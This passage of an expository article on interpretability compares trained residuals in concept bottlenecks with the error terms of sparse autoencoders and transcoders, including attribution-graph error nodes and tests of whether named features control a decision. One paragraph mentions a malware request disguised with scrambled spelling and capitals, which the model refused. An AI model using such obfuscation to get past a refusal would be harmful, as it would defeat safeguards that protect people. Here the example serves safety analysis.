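Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, used concepts that record whether a small molecule contains certain substructures. They measured target accuracy, the share of requests that succeed, and non-target accuracy, the share of other concepts that stay the same. The table gives these two accuracies, in that order, for adding a substructure.

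| Model | 10 balanced concepts | 35 weakly correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional generator | 16.1% / 78.2% | 15.1% / 79.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 32.0% / 54.8% | 13.5% / 72.7% |
| Concept controller | 18.8% / 66.7% | 13.3% / 70.7% |

With ten concepts, the bottleneck doubles the success rate but changes far more of the other substructures. If each concept were present in exactly half of molecules, an unrelated molecule would match on about half of the concepts, so 54.8% is poor, though invalid molecules may also have lowered this figure. With 35 concepts, the bottleneck is worse on both measures. However, it had higher target accuracy than the conditional generator when the researchers moved all the concepts to the nearest combination found in the training data, which suggests that some of the original requests were for impossible molecules.

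Balaji and colleagues suspect leakage, and their results support this. They describe no unknown channel, but their ten-concept model produced about 5,800 different valid molecules from 10,000 samples. Ten yes-or-no values have only 1,024 combinations, so the soft concept values or an undescribed channel must have carried information beyond the named substructures.

Simulated data allow a stricter test because the correct result of an edit is known. *scCBGM* (2026) uses a bottleneck generator to predict how a cell's gene activity would differ under another condition. Its simulator can change one concept, keep all the random influences fixed and generate the cell's true counterpart. Comparing the prediction with this counterpart shows both unwanted changes and requested changes that the generator failed to make.

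*When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) extends the approach to 240,000 simulated cells from 150 donors, 20 of whom are kept out of training. It tests whether changing a cell's tissue type gives the result expected for that donor. The residual should preserve the donor's own pattern of gene activity but no trace of the old tissue. The paper uses a kernel-based penalty, which can detect nonlinear dependence that a covariance penalty would miss. For photographs and real proteins, nobody has the true counterpart, so a similar test would need pairs that differ in one known property, such as two photographs of the same person with and without a smile.

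## Error terms in sparse-dictionary models compared with trained residuals

Designers add a residual to a concept bottleneck on purpose, but a similar leftover arises unintentionally when researchers break a trained language model's internal activity into many learned features. The researchers name the features they can interpret, but the full set of features never quite adds up to the original activity, and the difference is called the error term. When a researcher changes a named feature, the error term stays the same, just as a residual usually does when a birdwatcher corrects a wing concept.

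### How the error term arises

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it represents a token by an activation, a list of a few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary with far more feature vectors than the activation has numbers, and rebuilds each activation x from a few of them:

x = Σ_i a_i d_i + b + e.

Here d_i is a feature vector, a_i is the feature's strength on this token, b is a constant and e is the error term. Training makes e small while a sparsity rule keeps most strengths at zero. People name the features afterwards, mostly by reading the texts that activate them.

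A transcoder does the same for a step of computation. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The transcoder reads the MLP's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few features. The error term e is the difference between the real output and the prediction.

If only the squared error constrains the feature vectors, least-squares training gives e zero covariance with every a_i at the minimum, because otherwise adjusting d_i would reduce the error further. Zabounidis and colleagues needed a penalty to encourage this property in their residual. Nonlinear dependence can remain with either method.

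Suppose the signal "plural subject" is absent (0) in a third of texts, weak (0.4) in another third and strong (1) in the rest, and its feature switches on only for the strong signal. The best reconstruction is 1 when the feature is on and 0.2 when it is off. The error is 0 for strong signals, +0.2 for weak ones and −0.2 when there is no signal. Its covariance with the feature is zero, yet whenever the feature is off, one can tell from the sign of the error whether the subject is plural. Switching the feature off cannot remove the weak signal, because the feature is already off in those texts.

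### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits in 2024. Their method draws a graph of the SAE features that matter for a task and adds an error node wherever the features leave something out. *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a preliminary write-up of an AI Safety Camp project, explains the method and examines its error nodes.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built similar graphs from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs. They replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with these features. Without error terms, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably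 higher.

To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing error at every layer and token, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms were computed for it.

An attribution graph then shows how the tokens, features and error nodes contribute to the output. Error nodes influence later nodes, but nothing in the graph influences them, so anyone tracing an output back to its causes has to stop there. A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model.

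### What happens when someone changes a feature

Suppose an activation carries the plural signal with a strength of 3. The named feature reconstructs 2 of this, and the error term holds the other 1. Setting the feature to zero leaves a signal of 1, so the model may still choose a plural verb. Cancelling the signal would require setting the feature to −1, which is −0.5 times its original value. Ameisen and colleagues generally reverse a feature's sign instead of setting it to zero, a choice they discuss under the heading of unexplained variance. In this example, reversing the sign would overshoot, leaving a signal of −2 + 1 = −1.

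Error nodes at later layers also cause the graph to understate the effect of removing a signal. Suppose a later MLP turns the full signal into an output of 3, of which its transcoder reproduces 2, so the error node supplies 1. If someone removes the signal, the real MLP's output falls to zero. In the local replacement model, the transcoder's output falls to zero, but the error node still supplies 1 because nothing feeds into it.

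For this reason, the researchers check their graphs by changing features in the original network, where later MLPs can respond. They also made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew over further layers. Fixed error nodes are only one possible cause, and the researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation explains much of the difference in size.

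### How much influence comes from error nodes

The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. These figures measure how well the features reconstruct the MLP outputs, not how much the errors affect a prediction.

Two scores measure the error nodes' influence. Both use the absolute values of the graph's edge weights, scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to one. Every path traced backwards from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node, and the replacement score is the share of influence that reaches the tokens. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight given to influential ones.

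*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses 100 prompts to compare ways of choosing which transcoder features can be active. The first two rows of the table come from a single example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, so they are not averages.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Influence starting at error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each layer, one prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |
| Cross-layer, one prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
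| Per-Layer TopK | 0.894 | 0.577 | 42% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 0.889 | 0.578 | 42% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 0.902 | 0.617 | 38% |

In the 2026 comparison, errors supply about a tenth of a typical node's input, but around 40% of the influence on the output starts at an error node because the losses compound along a path. If 90% of the input is free of error at each of five steps, only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the influence can be traced back to the prompt.

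Path length also explains most of the difference between the first two rows. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path of 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. The corresponding estimates, 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60, are close to the replacement scores in the table.

The influence score ignores signs, so two error nodes that push equally hard in opposite directions both count in full, even though they cancel in the model. A 40% share of influence therefore doesn't mean that errors determine 40% of predictions.

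### What the errors contain

Early work suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its reconstruction increased a model's loss more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-ups in which this gap disappeared. They moved the activation along the difference between two real activations rather than in a random direction, which is probably a fairer comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction mostly points where real activations hardly vary, and training puts little pressure on the network to become sensitive to such changes.

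Engels and colleagues tested how well a linear map could predict a sparse dictionary's error from the activation. Using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted the map on 150,000 examples and evaluated it on another 97,000. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A similar linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

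Missing features would produce such a pattern. If a dictionary lacked one feature whose vector was perpendicular to all the others, the error would be exactly that feature's contribution to the activation, which is a linear function of the activation. The part of the error that the linear map can't predict seems to be different, because in the middle layers it stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features was similar, while the linear part shrank.

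The researchers also trained separate autoencoders on the linear and nonlinear parts of one dictionary's error. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated measure of interpretability. These differences are modest, but together with the scaling result they suggest that larger dictionaries alone won't remove the error.

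Both parts affect the model's predictions. Adding either one back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

The AI Safety Camp project used Gemma 2 2B and sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls", not "assistants". In the circuit that Marks and colleagues published, an error node at layer 17 directly influences a "plural subject" feature at layer 18, the most important feature up to that point. Part of the named feature's value therefore comes from an unnamed source.

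Removing the error nodes from the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model adds to, destroyed the model's performance on this task. Restoring a narrow group of features in later layers brought it back completely. The errors apparently carried information that the network later turned into features the dictionary could represent. One hypothesis in the write-up is that the network spreads these intermediate features over several layers, so no single-layer dictionary captures them, but the project did not get far enough to test this.

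### Comparison with a trained residual

The algebra is the same in both cases. If the next operation in a language model multiplies the activation by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = Σ_i a_i W d_i + Wb + We.

In a hybrid concept bottleneck with a linear label predictor, the scores are also the sum of a named part, W_c ĉ, and an unnamed part, W_r r, plus a constant. Espinosa Zarlenga treats a bypass in a concept bottleneck as one more concept representation, shared by all the concepts, which may leak information about any of them. This description also fits an error term. The main differences are in how training produces the named and unnamed parts.

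| | Trained residual | Dictionary error |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in training | Help to predict the label | None; training tries to shrink it |
| Dimensions | As many as the designer chooses | As many as the activation has |
| Network that uses it | Usually learns together with the residual | Usually trained earlier and frozen |
| Weights on the unnamed part | Can grow separately | The same matrix W that reads the features |
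| Named part | Concepts with labels | Features that people interpret afterwards |

An error term is safer than a jointly trained residual in one respect. In joint training, a label predictor can move weight from the "black wing" concept to a copy of it in the residual. A frozen language model can't do this because its weights were fixed before the dictionary was trained. A worse dictionary makes the error larger but doesn't change what the network computes from a given activation.

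However, the frozen network was also never trained to rely on the dictionary's features over the error term. It uses the plural signal wherever its own training put it, and the dictionary captures as much of that signal as its size and sparsity allow. A correction loss can train a label predictor to follow the named value when it disagrees with the residual, but a frozen network gets no such training. Steerling-8B, the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoids this problem by training the network together with its named concepts and their remainder.

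Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense side channel to sparse autoencoders, because some parts of the activation seem hard to represent with sparse features. The channel would turn some of the error into a trained residual. The reported error would shrink even though nobody had named anything new, so an attribution graph should still show the channel as unexplained.

### Which tests carry over

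Removing the error term corresponds to bottleneck mode, so the 50% agreement between the 18-layer model and its replacement is a rough counterpart of SIS, measured on a selection of harder tokens. It is stricter than SIS in that the replacement drops the errors at every layer and the resulting mistakes accumulate, but less strict in that transcoders replace only the MLPs. Information can still travel from the prompt to the output through attention without passing through any feature, so even perfect agreement would not show that the model worked as a strict bottleneck.

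Swapping carries over as well, and language offers better pairs than photographs do. Marks and colleagues run the model on two matched inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure each node's effect as

effect = m(first input, with the node's value from the second) − m(first input).

For this task, m is the score of the plural verb minus that of the singular verb. Applying the formula to an error node swaps only the error. The two inputs differ mainly in grammatical number, so the swapped value is less likely to bring in irrelevant information than a value from a random text. The method normally estimates these effects from gradients to limit computation. For the residual-stream errors in Gemma 2 2B, the AI Safety Camp project found that one such estimate closely matched the effects measured by swapping the errors.

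Comparing a model's outputs with and without a reconstruction is useful, but how good the reconstruction looks depends on the scale. Researchers often report the share of loss that the reconstruction recovers. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2. Deleting the activation raises the loss to 12, and replacing the activation with its reconstruction raises it to 3. The reconstruction recovers 90% of the loss, but a rise from 2 to 3 is a large deterioration for a language model.

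Ratios can also mislead when the original model has almost no preference between answers, because the denominator is then near zero and the ratio can take extreme values. The AI Safety Camp project measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained when only a circuit of about 1,000 nodes was active. The average ratio was 0.833 across all sentences, but 0.526 across those where the original model clearly preferred the correct verb.

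The true-concept test is hard to apply to sparse-dictionary models because nobody knows a feature's true strength on a given token, whereas a birdwatcher can say whether a wing is black. Without true values, researchers can't compute an ordinary intervention curve, S_int or L_int. They could label texts for a property like plural subjects and choose a feature to represent it, but a correction might then fail only because the feature was mislabelled. Training penalties such as SIS regularization can't change a frozen network. They could at most shape the dictionary, for example by favouring features that preserve the model's output.

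### Whether a small error means that named features are in control

Smaller errors make control by the features more likely. Engels and colleagues found that the damage to predictions was roughly proportional to error size, and Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries gave higher completeness and replacement scores. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs also predicted many effects of changing features. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model.

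When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself. The named features therefore had real control over the last digit. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding the 6 to itself, so the features' names don't fully predict the effect of suppressing them.

A small average error is weak evidence that the error term matters little to any particular decision. If an activation encodes 20 independent properties with equal variance and a dictionary captures 19 of them perfectly, the error is only 5% of the variance. But a decision that depends only on the twentieth property would depend entirely on the error term.

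Real errors are also unevenly spread. Engels and colleagues found that larger autoencoders mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Ameisen and colleagues describe a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the features related to refusal. A safety reviewer would most want to understand cases like this, but an average over ordinary prompts would reveal little about them.

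Reducing the error may not improve predictions of what a change will do. When Ameisen and colleagues compared changes in the local replacement model with the same changes in the original model, larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and clearly worse at predicting their size. A dictionary can reproduce every activation on ordinary text but compute it differently from the original model. For example, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, whereas the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. If the original model uses the chain, the cross-layer transcoder's simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism, even if its error is small.

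A low error doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the MLP's own neurons. Including every neuron leaves no error and gives a replacement score of 1.0, even though many neurons respond to several unrelated things. When only 10 to 100 units could be active, transcoders from the Gemma Scope collection scored higher than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

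So a small error is not enough to conclude that the named features control a decision. The decision itself has to be tested.

To test whether the named features or the error terms control the verb after "The girls that the assistants hate", a researcher can keep the features and replace only the error terms with those from the same sentence with "girl". If the model then switches to a singular verb, the error terms control the agreement, even if they make up only a few percent of the activation. If the verb stays plural, and swapping the features alone makes it singular, the features control it.
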